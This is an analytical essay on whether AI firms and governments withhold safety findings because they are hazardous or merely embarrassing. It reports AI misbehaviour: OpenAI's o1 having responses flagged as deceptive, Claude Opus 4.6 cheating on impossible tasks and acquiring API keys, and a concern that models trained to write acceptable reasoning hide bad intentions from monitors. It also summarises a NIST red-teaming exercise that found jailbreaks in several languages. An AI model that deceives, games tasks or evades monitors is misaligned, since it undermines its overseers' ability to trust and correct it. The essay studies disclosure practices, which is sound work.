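OpenAI has published capability results that are somewhat hazardous. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity had emerged once its models passed a certain score in training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In Bostrom's terms this is an idea hazard, since any well-funded group can learn from it that such a model is possible and roughly how good its training must be. Pachocki had a public-spirited reason to disclose this, since he was arguing for limits on development. But if OpenAI claims that the bare fact of a failed safeguard is too dangerous to reveal, it will have to explain why that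 fact is more dangerous than the one Pachocki disclosed.

OpenAI has also shown how to publish a hazardous result safely. In its 2023 safety document for GPT-4, it described how a tester connected the model to chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a given compound. The published example used a leukemia drug, and OpenAI said the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Firms can often report a safety failure in the same way, by using a benign example.

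Applying this comparison to the German wiki incident would be unfair, because OpenAI didn't cite information hazard as its reason for silence, so we can't accuse it of applying that reason inconsistently. We can still criticize the reasons it did give.

### Fear of panic

No AI firm is known to have given fear of public panic as its reason for withholding a safety finding. OpenAI's reported reluctance to publish problems without solutions is similar, but it doesn't depend on a fear of panic. Anyone who accuses an AI firm of using fear of panic as an excuse is therefore guessing.

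If a firm did claim that people are too fragile to hear that a filter failed, its own executives' public warnings would make the claim hard to believe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and two months later Pachocki warned of an "avalanche" of advances in AI training as soon as 2027.

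The firm could reply that an essay differs from a test result in two ways. An executive can choose his words and propose a remedy in the same essay, as Amodei and Pachocki both did, whereas people may misread a raw number. A warning about the future also gives nobody a reason to stop using a product today. The second difference is real, but it mostly protects the firm. A general warning spreads the blame across the industry and makes the technology sound powerful, while customers who learn of a specific failure know which product to avoid. An executive's frightening essay therefore isn't proof that his company is candid about its own models.

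### Trade secrets

A firm that keeps technical facts secret from competitors should keep them secret even when releasing them would help it. OpenAI provided an unusually good test of this in November 2026, when it published a measure called log-perplexity for its base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* described such data as closely guarded trade secrets at most leading AI companies.

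A base model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average over all the tokens, and reverse the sign. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent. A later model scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47 percent. Pachocki said this later model had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

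OpenAI released scores for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Some of the acceleration may be an artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the AI newsletter thezvi, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, and that the company admits the sample of code is small.

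As Pachocki pointed out, faster progress is alarming if safety work can't keep up, so OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the figures. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) called the disclosure "great and rare transparency". Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, thanked the company.

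The figures were also flattering, because they indicated to customers and investors that OpenAI's models were improving faster than ever. They also supported a proposal for common limits that would bind its rivals too. A company protecting trade secrets for purely commercial reasons might have made the same choice.

OpenAI can point to a relevant difference between these scores and the secrets it keeps. The scores show how well the training worked, while details of a model's size, data and training methods would help a rival copy it. The company made a similar distinction in its 2023 GPT-4 report, which included a chart of prediction error, also measured on the company's own code, to show that it could forecast a large model's performance from much smaller ones. But the chart gave computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers couldn't tell how much OpenAI had used.

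This distinction is sensible, and it applies to other secrets too. If it is safe to publish measurements of success but not recipes, trade secrecy can't justify withholding how often OpenAI's monitoring misses bad behavior by its models, because that rate is also a measurement.

Other firms came under pressure to match the disclosure. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its base model, measured on OpenAI's test set with permission. Anthropic had not published an equivalent. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspected that the redacted parts of an outside review of Anthropic contained similar scores, though he said he had no private information. thezvi's post includes the argument that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI has released them.

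That argument is too hasty. OpenAI said the release harmed it competitively and that it was willing to accept the harm. A firm with worse scores would be harmed more, and so might one whose scores would reveal a recent breakthrough. Another innocent explanation doesn't involve trade secrets. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi points out that it was in a legally sensitive quiet period until December 14. Investors could also sue if an important number had been left out of the documents for the share sale. Microsoft has been a listed company for decades and didn't have this problem. The quiet period explanation will be easy to check because the period ends on a known date.

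### Results that are "too preliminary"

A firm that withholds alarming results until it has confirmed them should also confirm reassuring results before publishing them. A study that OpenAI published in January 2024 shows why this is difficult.

The company tested whether GPT-4 would help someone plan a biological attack. It recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in the subject. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25.

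Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". The company had used a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when researchers make many comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, a result must have a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This reduces the risk of false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, objected to the correction and found the results worrying.

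Marcus had a point, because in a study of biological weapons a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. But the larger problem is that failing to find a significant effect doesn't show that the effect is small. Suppose the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess for illustration. With 25 experts in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.1 points. The true benefit could then be anything from slightly below zero to about 2 points. If 2 points would be a dangerous amount of help, the study was too small to show whether GPT-4 was dangerous or safe.

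A firm that held alarming and reassuring results to the same standard would decide in advance how much help counts as dangerous. It would announce an alarming result only if the data showed at least that much help, and a reassuring one only if the data ruled out that much help. It would report anything in between as inconclusive.

OpenAI came fairly close to this. It published the averages that made GPT-4 look somewhat helpful to an attacker, called them inconclusive, and asked for more research. It claimed too much only in saying "at most". OpenAI is not known to have withheld a similar but alarming study as too preliminary, so outsiders can make only half of the comparison. In July 2025 it even applied a looser standard to bad news. It announced that it would treat its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and add safeguards, while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that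 the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

### When a firm has several reasons

A firm often has more than one reason for secrecy, or changes its reasons over time. OpenAI has done both, and its early emails are unusually revealing about why.

When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, though, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied that he agreed.

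The email counts against OpenAI because the founders had privately accepted a plan that the public didn't know about, and a self-interested reason for openness that they hadn't advertised. But it also counts in the company's favor, because Sutskever was answering an article about the danger that an unscrupulous group could use published research to build an unsafe AI. OpenAI had no product to protect in January 2016, so it did not make up its safety argument later to defend its sales. By the standard of the census case, the reason came before the decision. OpenAI released the email in March 2024, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, and presumably chose emails that helped its case.

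OpenAI cited misuse when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, it cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and methods. Both reasons could be true, since the same details could help rival companies and reckless ones.

In such cases we can ask whether the firm would have made the same choice if only one of the reasons had applied. The US Supreme Court used a similar test in a 1989 sex discrimination case. An employer that had been partly influenced by an employee's sex could avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

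Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition for withholding details about GPT-4, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to be so open in its early years. So OpenAI would probably have withheld the same details without any safety concern. This doesn't make the safety reason a pretext, because he believed it and was frank about how much it mattered. But readers who saw only the GPT-4 report couldn't have known which reason mattered more.

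OpenAI kept another secret in September 2024, when it released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the full text for signs of trouble, such as plans to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that the text would be useful for monitoring only if the company didn't train the model to make it presentable, and said it didn't want to show customers text it hadn't trained the model to make presentable.

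When OpenAI launched o1, it published several complete examples of the model's raw reasoning, which made the model look impressive. This exception is consistent with both of OpenAI's reasons for hiding the rest. Competitors could have trained their own models on millions of such examples but not on a handful, and staff could check a handful for offensive content. OpenAI also reported that an automated monitor had flagged about 0.8 percent of the model's responses as deceptive, so it didn't use the secrecy to hide that alarming result.

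In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival model that showed users its full reasoning. Altman soon said that OpenAI would show a more detailed version of its own models' reasoning, and he credited R1 for the change. OpenAI released fuller summaries within days. R1 changed the market but didn't weaken the argument about monitoring, so OpenAI had probably kept the earlier summaries short at least partly for commercial reasons.

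In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone could download and run, with their raw reasoning visible. It advised developers not to show that reasoning directly to their users, because the company hadn't trained it to be presentable and it might contain harmful or false material. OpenAI repeated its concern about showing people unfiltered text even though it no longer had a secret to protect, which suggests the concern was sincere, although the company gave up very little by offering this advice.

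## Did the withheld material prove dangerous or only embarrassing?

A firm can follow its stated reason for secrecy consistently and still be wrong about the danger. To find out, somebody has to apply the outcome test, which means reading what the firm withheld and judging whether publishing it would have hurt anyone. Government secrets are useful examples because many become public after a few decades, occasionally with the memos in which officials discussed why to keep them secret.

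### A bomber crash and a set of injections

On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force offered them the surviving crew as witnesses but refused to hand over the report, swearing that its release would seriously hamper national security. The trial judge asked to read the report to check this claim. The government refused, so he took its negligence as proven and the widows won.

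In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned the judgment without reading the report. The widows settled for 75 percent of the original award. The case became the basis for the government's modern privilege to keep military secrets out of court.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered the report on his crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret electronic gear but gave no details about it, and the rest described the negligence behind the crash. By the outcome test, the report looks embarrassing rather than dangerous.

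The families went back to court, claiming that the Air Force had deceived the judges, and lost. A federal appeals court held in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005) that they had to prove intentional fraud, which they couldn't do if the Air Force's statements had a reasonable, truthful reading. The Secretary of the Air Force had objected to disclosing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". The families said "its" meant the secret equipment. The appeals judges thought it more naturally meant the airplane. On that reading, the Air Force had claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29, which the report did discuss. The widows' lawyers had read the sentence the same way in the original case.

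The court therefore didn't decide that the report was dangerous. In a footnote, Aldisert listed some details the report did reveal about the mission, including the squadron's name and the need for a plane that could fly at 20,000 feet and above. He thought it nearly impossible to determine fifty years later what would have interested a Soviet spy. That is a fair warning about the outcome test, but accepting it without limit would excuse almost any old secret. We do know that the Soviets had taken apart American B-29s that landed on their territory during the war, and that by 1947 they were flying their own copy. The Air Force could also have blacked out the squadron's name and let the widows read about the engine.

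Officials' motives are much clearer in the case of the plutonium injections. During and just after the Second World War, doctors working for the American atomic bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to see how the body absorbed and excreted it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a former senior medical officer on the project, recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients, arguing that the report would reveal nothing beyond what the declassification guide already allowed.

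The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the project in January 1947, overruled him. *The AEC's Reaction*, by ACHRE, an advisory committee that President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate radiation experiments on people, quotes the AEC declassification officer who reviewed the report. He called it the most dangerous of the documents, but the dangers he described were a "very poor effect on the public" and a "devastating lawsuit". On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC sent a colleague a memorandum that ACHRE lists as "Medical Experiments on Humans". He wanted no document on such experiments released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

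That summer, the directors of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory judged that declassifying the reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused to declassify them, on the grounds that the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment. ACHRE concluded that the AEC had kept the injections secret because of concerns about public relations and legal liability, and evidently not for reasons directly related to national security.

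The committee could be that definite because officials had put their reasons in writing. An investigator with only the medical report would have seen measurements of plutonium, a bomb material, and might reasonably have assumed that the secrecy was about bombs. The secrecy also kept a fuller 1950 report on the injections from the public until 1971, even though widely used plutonium safety procedures were based on its data.

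In 1947 the AEC also decided that it could declassify its secret human experiments only if they met its new standards, which required the patient's consent and some hope that the treatment would help. An AI firm that published only the safety tests its models had passed would be following much the same rule.

### How often do secrets survive an appeal?

American officials may no longer classify a document for the reasons Haywood gave. Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), bars them from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency, or to restrain competition. They must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. Because the ban concerns an official's purpose, officials may still classify an embarrassing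 document if it is also dangerous.

Someone who thinks a document no longer needs to be secret can ask the agency concerned to review it, and can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the National Archives, the White House's security staff and the departments that hold most of the secrets, such as Defense and State. The figures up to 2019 come from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). The 2024 figures come from the *Annual Report to the President of the United States* by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system.

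| Fiscal years | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

Over its first two decades or so, the panel released all or part of three quarters of the documents appealed to it. People choose which documents to appeal, so we can't infer from this rate that three quarters of American secrets needn't be secret. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) counted 1,195 pending appeals and found that three researchers had filed 820 of them. Experienced historians tend to ask for records that interest them and that they have some hope of getting. Between 2015 and 2019, the panel released all or part of 93 percent of the documents appealed by one of the three, Peter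 Pesavento, but only 69 percent of those appealed by another, William Burr.

The panel also decides whether a document needs protection now, not whether it ever did. LLRX notes that appeals routinely take more than a decade. The papers about American involvement in Laos in 1961 that the panel fully declassified in fiscal 2024 may well have been sensitive in 1961. Often the panel isn't overruling an agency's decision. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) explains that more than half of the pending appeals are there because an agency missed a deadline.

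The figures show that agencies kept many documents secret after the danger had passed. The panel's members have good reason to be careful with secrets, so a document they release in full is probably harmless by then. But the figures don't show how many of those documents officials had classified to avoid embarrassment.

### GPT-2, the model that was too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs of text. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. According to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the full version to spread fake news, spam and disinformation. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI also withheld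 the code and the training data.

OpenAI announced the alarming finding from its work on GPT-2, that a machine could now write text good enough for propaganda, and withheld what people would need to act on it, including the full model. Releasing the model wouldn't have embarrassed the company, and some critics thought the announcement was a bid for publicity. The GPT-2 case therefore tests whether OpenAI judged the hazard correctly rather than whether it concealed a failure.

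The company then released larger versions in stages, one with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. Its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, says the purpose was to allow time between releases to study the risks and benefits. OpenAI's August progress report, *GPT-2* (2019), announced a plan to release the full model within a few months, but added that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change this plan. OpenAI had thus named in advance some evidence that might make it stop, which a firm looking for an excuse for secrecy would be less likely to do.

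On November 5 OpenAI released the full model with its code. Its announcement, *GPT-2*, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. But it also reported that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that the model could produce harmful material after further training on selected text, and that software had trouble detecting what it wrote. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and that determined people could build such a model without its help.

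By November, when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, withholding it was probably protecting very little. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own replica of the full model, and other developers had since released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, and that it was releasing the full model to help people detect GPT-2's output.

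Critics had argued from the beginning that the caution was unnecessary. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. To people who agreed with her, nine months without apparent harm looked like vindication. OpenAI's defenders could answer that the caution may have prevented harm during that time.

The nine months before the full release are weak evidence for either side. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no misuse, but that report mostly covered what people had done with the smaller versions. The period after November is better evidence. No serious misuse of GPT-2 became widely known, which counts against the more dramatic fears about it. But readers usually can't tell which model wrote a fake product review, so a lot of small-scale misuse could have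 gone unnoticed.

The absence of visible misuse is stronger evidence that the model was safe if misuse would have been easy to notice. Suppose someone in 2019 thought the full model had a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model had a 90 percent chance of causing harm that the public would notice, seeing no harm should lower her estimate to 9 percent. If a dangerous model had only a 30 percent chance of causing such harm, her estimate should fall to 41 percent.

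Caution can also be reasonable when it turns out to be unnecessary. If OpenAI had thought there was a 5 percent chance of serious harm, and that a few months' delay would hinder researchers only slightly, it could sensibly have waited even though the delay would prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20. Outsiders can't tell from a single harmless release whether such an estimate was too high. If a firm recorded its estimate for each of a hundred such decisions, they could check whether harm followed about as often as predicted, at least for the material that the firm or someone else eventually released.

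OpenAI was right about what people would eventually do with such models. In May 2024 it reported disrupting five covert influence operations that used its much stronger later models, although none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result. The danger may have been real but still several years away when OpenAI withheld its earlier model.

### A government study that never came out

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days trying to break AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The systems included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's tool for generating video avatars. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian,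 Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

NIST never published the finished report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes a WIRED article in which several people familiar with the matter said NIST had held the report back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent agency, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

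One participant suspected opposition to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, which suggests the change of president can't be the whole explanation. In July 2025 the Trump administration's own AI plan called for this kind of testing.

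In The Decoder's account, nobody defends the decision by saying that the attacks were too dangerous to publish. That defense would have been plausible, at least for the details. Meta can't fix the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded, and a full list of working attacks would have been hazardous and politically awkward. But NIST could have published a summary. For example, the researchers had found that some categories in NIST's own guidelines for testing AI were too vague to use, and publishing that would not have helped an attacker. Company representatives attended the exercise, so withholding the report mainly kept the findings from others who used or tested similar systems.

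### Why the outcome test can mislead

These cases became known because someone declassified a document, released a model or talked to a reporter, and people don't choose what to disclose at random. Employees who would leak an embarrassing memo may refuse to leak a method for making a poison, and a responsible journalist wouldn't print it. Suppose a firm has withheld 100 findings, 80 of them hazardous and 20 merely embarrassing. If half of the embarrassing findings leak but only one in 40 of the hazardous ones, the public will see ten embarrassing findings and two hazardous ones. It will conclude that the firm mostly hides embarrassments, even though most of the withheld findings are hazardous.

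Official releases are similarly biased toward harmless material, because a careful government or firm publishes old material only once it is safe. The bias reverses if a firm chooses what to show a skeptical visitor, since it can pick its most frightening items.

Hazards can also fade over time. GPT-2's full model seems harmless today partly because anyone can download far better ones. In February 2019, when OpenAI had to decide whether to release it, hardly anyone had seen a computer write a convincing news story.

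Withheld material is sometimes no longer dangerous when it is released because people used the delay to prepare. If the invented laboratory replaces its old poison filter everywhere and then releases the prompts that beat the old one, a reviewer will find that none of them work, even though they were dangerous while the laboratory withheld them. A firm deserves credit for this only if it was working on a repair during the delay, which its records should show.

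Knowing how things turned out also distorts people's judgment. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century. He told some of them how it had ended, and they rated that ending as more likely, given the earlier events, than people who weren't told. Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so the effect didn't depend on the ending being true. Likewise, if someone had used GPT-2 in a major fraud in December 2019, many people would have called its release reckless, even though the fraud wouldn't have changed what OpenAI knew when it decided to release the model.

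Withheld material can also be both hazardous and embarrassing. The failure of a filter that people rely on today is both, and it becomes more so as reliance on the filter grows. If a withheld document would have humiliated the firm, the firm had a selfish reason for secrecy, but it may have had a good one too.

### A fairer way to run it

An investigator can avoid most of these problems by sampling at random from everything the firm withheld, including findings whose existence it never disclosed. She would need the kind of complete register that regulators keep for drug trials. Some outside reviewers now read redacted passages before a firm publishes a document. They don't have to rely on leaks, but they see only the passages in that document.

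For each finding in the sample, she should assemble what the firm knew on the day it decided, such as which flaws it had repaired and what was already public. People with the right expertise can then judge how much harm publication could reasonably have been expected to do, ignoring anything that happened later. Whether the material is still dangerous matters for deciding whether to publish it now, but not for judging whether the firm was right to withhold it.

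The raters shouldn't know whether a finding was good or bad news for the firm. If prompts beat a filter, the investigator can't easily hide that it failed, but can tell raters only that it is widely used, not whose it is. The prompts would be equally useful to a poisoner whether the filter was the firm's own, which would be bad news for the firm, or a competitor's, which would be good news. This won't work for famous incidents, which raters would recognize.

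Some findings are dangerous only in combination. Obama's order lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that needs protection. Raters who saw one finding at a time would miss this danger, so the investigator should show them closely related findings together.

She should also mix in findings that the firm published, without telling the raters which are which. For example, if a firm has withheld 500 findings, she could draw 60 of them at random, add 60 random published ones, and have a separate group rate how embarrassing each would be for the firm.

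| | Withheld | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 33 | 3 |
| Harmless but embarrassing | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless and not embarrassing | 9 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

Hazard would justify withholding 55 percent of the findings this firm kept secret. Another 30 percent were embarrassing but harmless, with a margin of error of about 11 points. We can judge whether that share is high by comparing it with the published findings. If the firm's staff were withholding harmless findings only by honest mistake, embarrassing findings should be about as common among the harmless ones they withheld as among the harmless ones they published. Instead, 67 percent of the harmless findings they withheld were embarrassing, compared with 21 percent of those they published, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Unless the raters missed some real danger in the embarrassing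 findings, embarrassment probably influenced what the firm withheld.

ISOO, which oversees classification for the American government, already samples secrets in a limited way. It aims to review about 1 percent of the documents in which an agency reuses already classified information. In fiscal 2024 it checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common was a missing list of sources, so this figure is weak evidence of how many documents needed to be secret. The inspectors also had trouble finding documents to review. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most turned out to be email replies and forwards. An AI firm's register could have the same flaw, so an investigator should check the entries before drawing a sample.

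## What have outside reviewers found when they read withheld AI safety material?

The judge in the widows' lawsuit over the B-29 crash wanted to read the secret accident report and check it against the Air Force's reason for hiding it. Since 2025 Anthropic has let staff at METR, an outside nonprofit that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, make this kind of comparison with some of its safety documents.

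### Reading behind the black bars

The documents were sabotage risk reports, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes, for instance by secretly undermining its safety research. In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft of the first report, including the passages it planned to remove, and asked for public comment on the argument and the redactions.

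In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers judged the redactions by four criteria:

- Scope: what Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
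- Materiality: whether any redacted passage mattered to a substantive disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the redacted material fell under those reasons. METR found the redactions justified on balance, because publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact.

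A training recipe is valuable to competitors but, under the outcome test, often neither hazardous nor embarrassing. METR accepted this competitive value as a legitimate reason for secrecy. Someone who thinks only public safety can justify withholding safety information would judge the same passages more harshly.

Two of the redacted facts were material: an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown between earlier models and Claude Opus 4, and a description of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. METR needed these facts to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether Anthropic's argument also covered the newer model. It recommended that Anthropic summarize them, and the final report included a statement that METR had received the information.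 METR thought Anthropic was right to redact the details, though it couldn't directly verify the compute estimates.

These facts helped Anthropic's case, since METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low. Anthropic therefore kept a trade secret even though publishing it would have made a reassuring claim more convincing. A firm that sincerely followed its stated reason for redacting would do the same.

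### Five redactions in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies the same four criteria to the five redactions in Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labeled four of the redacted passages "intellectual property protection". METR thought these labels were appropriate overall, but said that one of the passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labeled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

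METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

METR ran the outcome test on these five passages and did not report finding any that were merely embarrassing. It also ran part of the consistency test by checking whether each stated reason was true of the redacted text. The label on the fourth passage was slightly wrong, and readers who saw only the redacted version could not have discovered this.

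In the two reviews, Anthropic appears to have followed the same rule whether the facts helped it or hurt it, although two cases can't establish a habit. Both times, it kept private the details of how one model differed from the last. In 2025, those details were reassuring. In 2026, Anthropic privately told METR how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training, which made METR less confident, because the changes were plausibly big enough that the older model's good behavior was not strong evidence about the new one. METR reworded one of its criticisms to reveal less about these details, but still published it.

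### Findings that never reached the document

Reviewers who check redactions can't detect a finding the company never wrote into the document, such as the failure of the hypothetical laboratory's old filter.

Anthropic gave METR various pieces of information that were not in the company's risk report. METR acknowledged that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave each of them out. The symmetry test would require a list of all such omissions.

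Some of the omitted information became public because METR mentioned it. METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers were reassuring. When Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks that were impossible to do honestly, it generally discussed the cheating in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it. Other answers were less reassuring. METR learned more about the model's tendency to acquire API keys, which work like passwords for software, including that the tendency had no clear source. It also learned that an automated check for bad incentives had failed to run on 4 percent of the environments in which Anthropic trained the model, though a basic human review found no sign that these were worse than the rest.

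These answers are a poor sample of everything Anthropic left out, so counting them as good or bad news would not reliably measure a disclosure gap. METR asked about things that worried it, and Anthropic had the strongest incentive to answer when the answer would remove the worry.

Questions from outside reviewers can also uncover alarming facts that the company has missed. During the 2025 review, METR asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on its models' written reasoning. This matters because a model that learns to write acceptable reasoning may learn to leave out its bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one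 by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### The sixteenth answer

METR next reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted METR to comment on. But the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR again did not review whether Anthropic should have withheld this evidence.

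Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It reported that none of them thought the model could. The company had already disclosed that five of the 16 first gave more alarming answers, and that it then contacted those five to clarify what they meant.

METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 percent and one had not answered.

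Anthropic also showed METR the survey itself. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee's estimate of 40 percent would have counted as reassuring. A table containing the main question described the capabilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR worried that this wording might encourage employees to understate what the model could do.

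None of these details would help anyone build a weapon, and competitors seem unlikely to profit from them. By the outcome test, they were embarrassing but harmless to publish. The section had no redactions for METR to assess, so a review limited to redactions would have missed these details.

These findings are still weak evidence of self-serving secrecy. Anthropic may simply have summarized the survey carelessly. It gave METR the information that exposed the mistake and removed nothing from METR's review. METR expected the company to correct its report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's published evidence was inadequate to establish this. It agreed only because of other evidence, such as the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

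### A veto that outsiders could notice

METR did these reviews under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read each one before publication. It made no changes in 2025, but in both 2026 reviews it had the right to veto publication. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

Such a veto could make any set of published reviews misleading, because the worst ones might never appear. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, people would have had good reason to suspect that the review was unfavorable, just as Grossman's buyers suspect an unlabeled box of apples. They would have had no such reason if the review had been secret.

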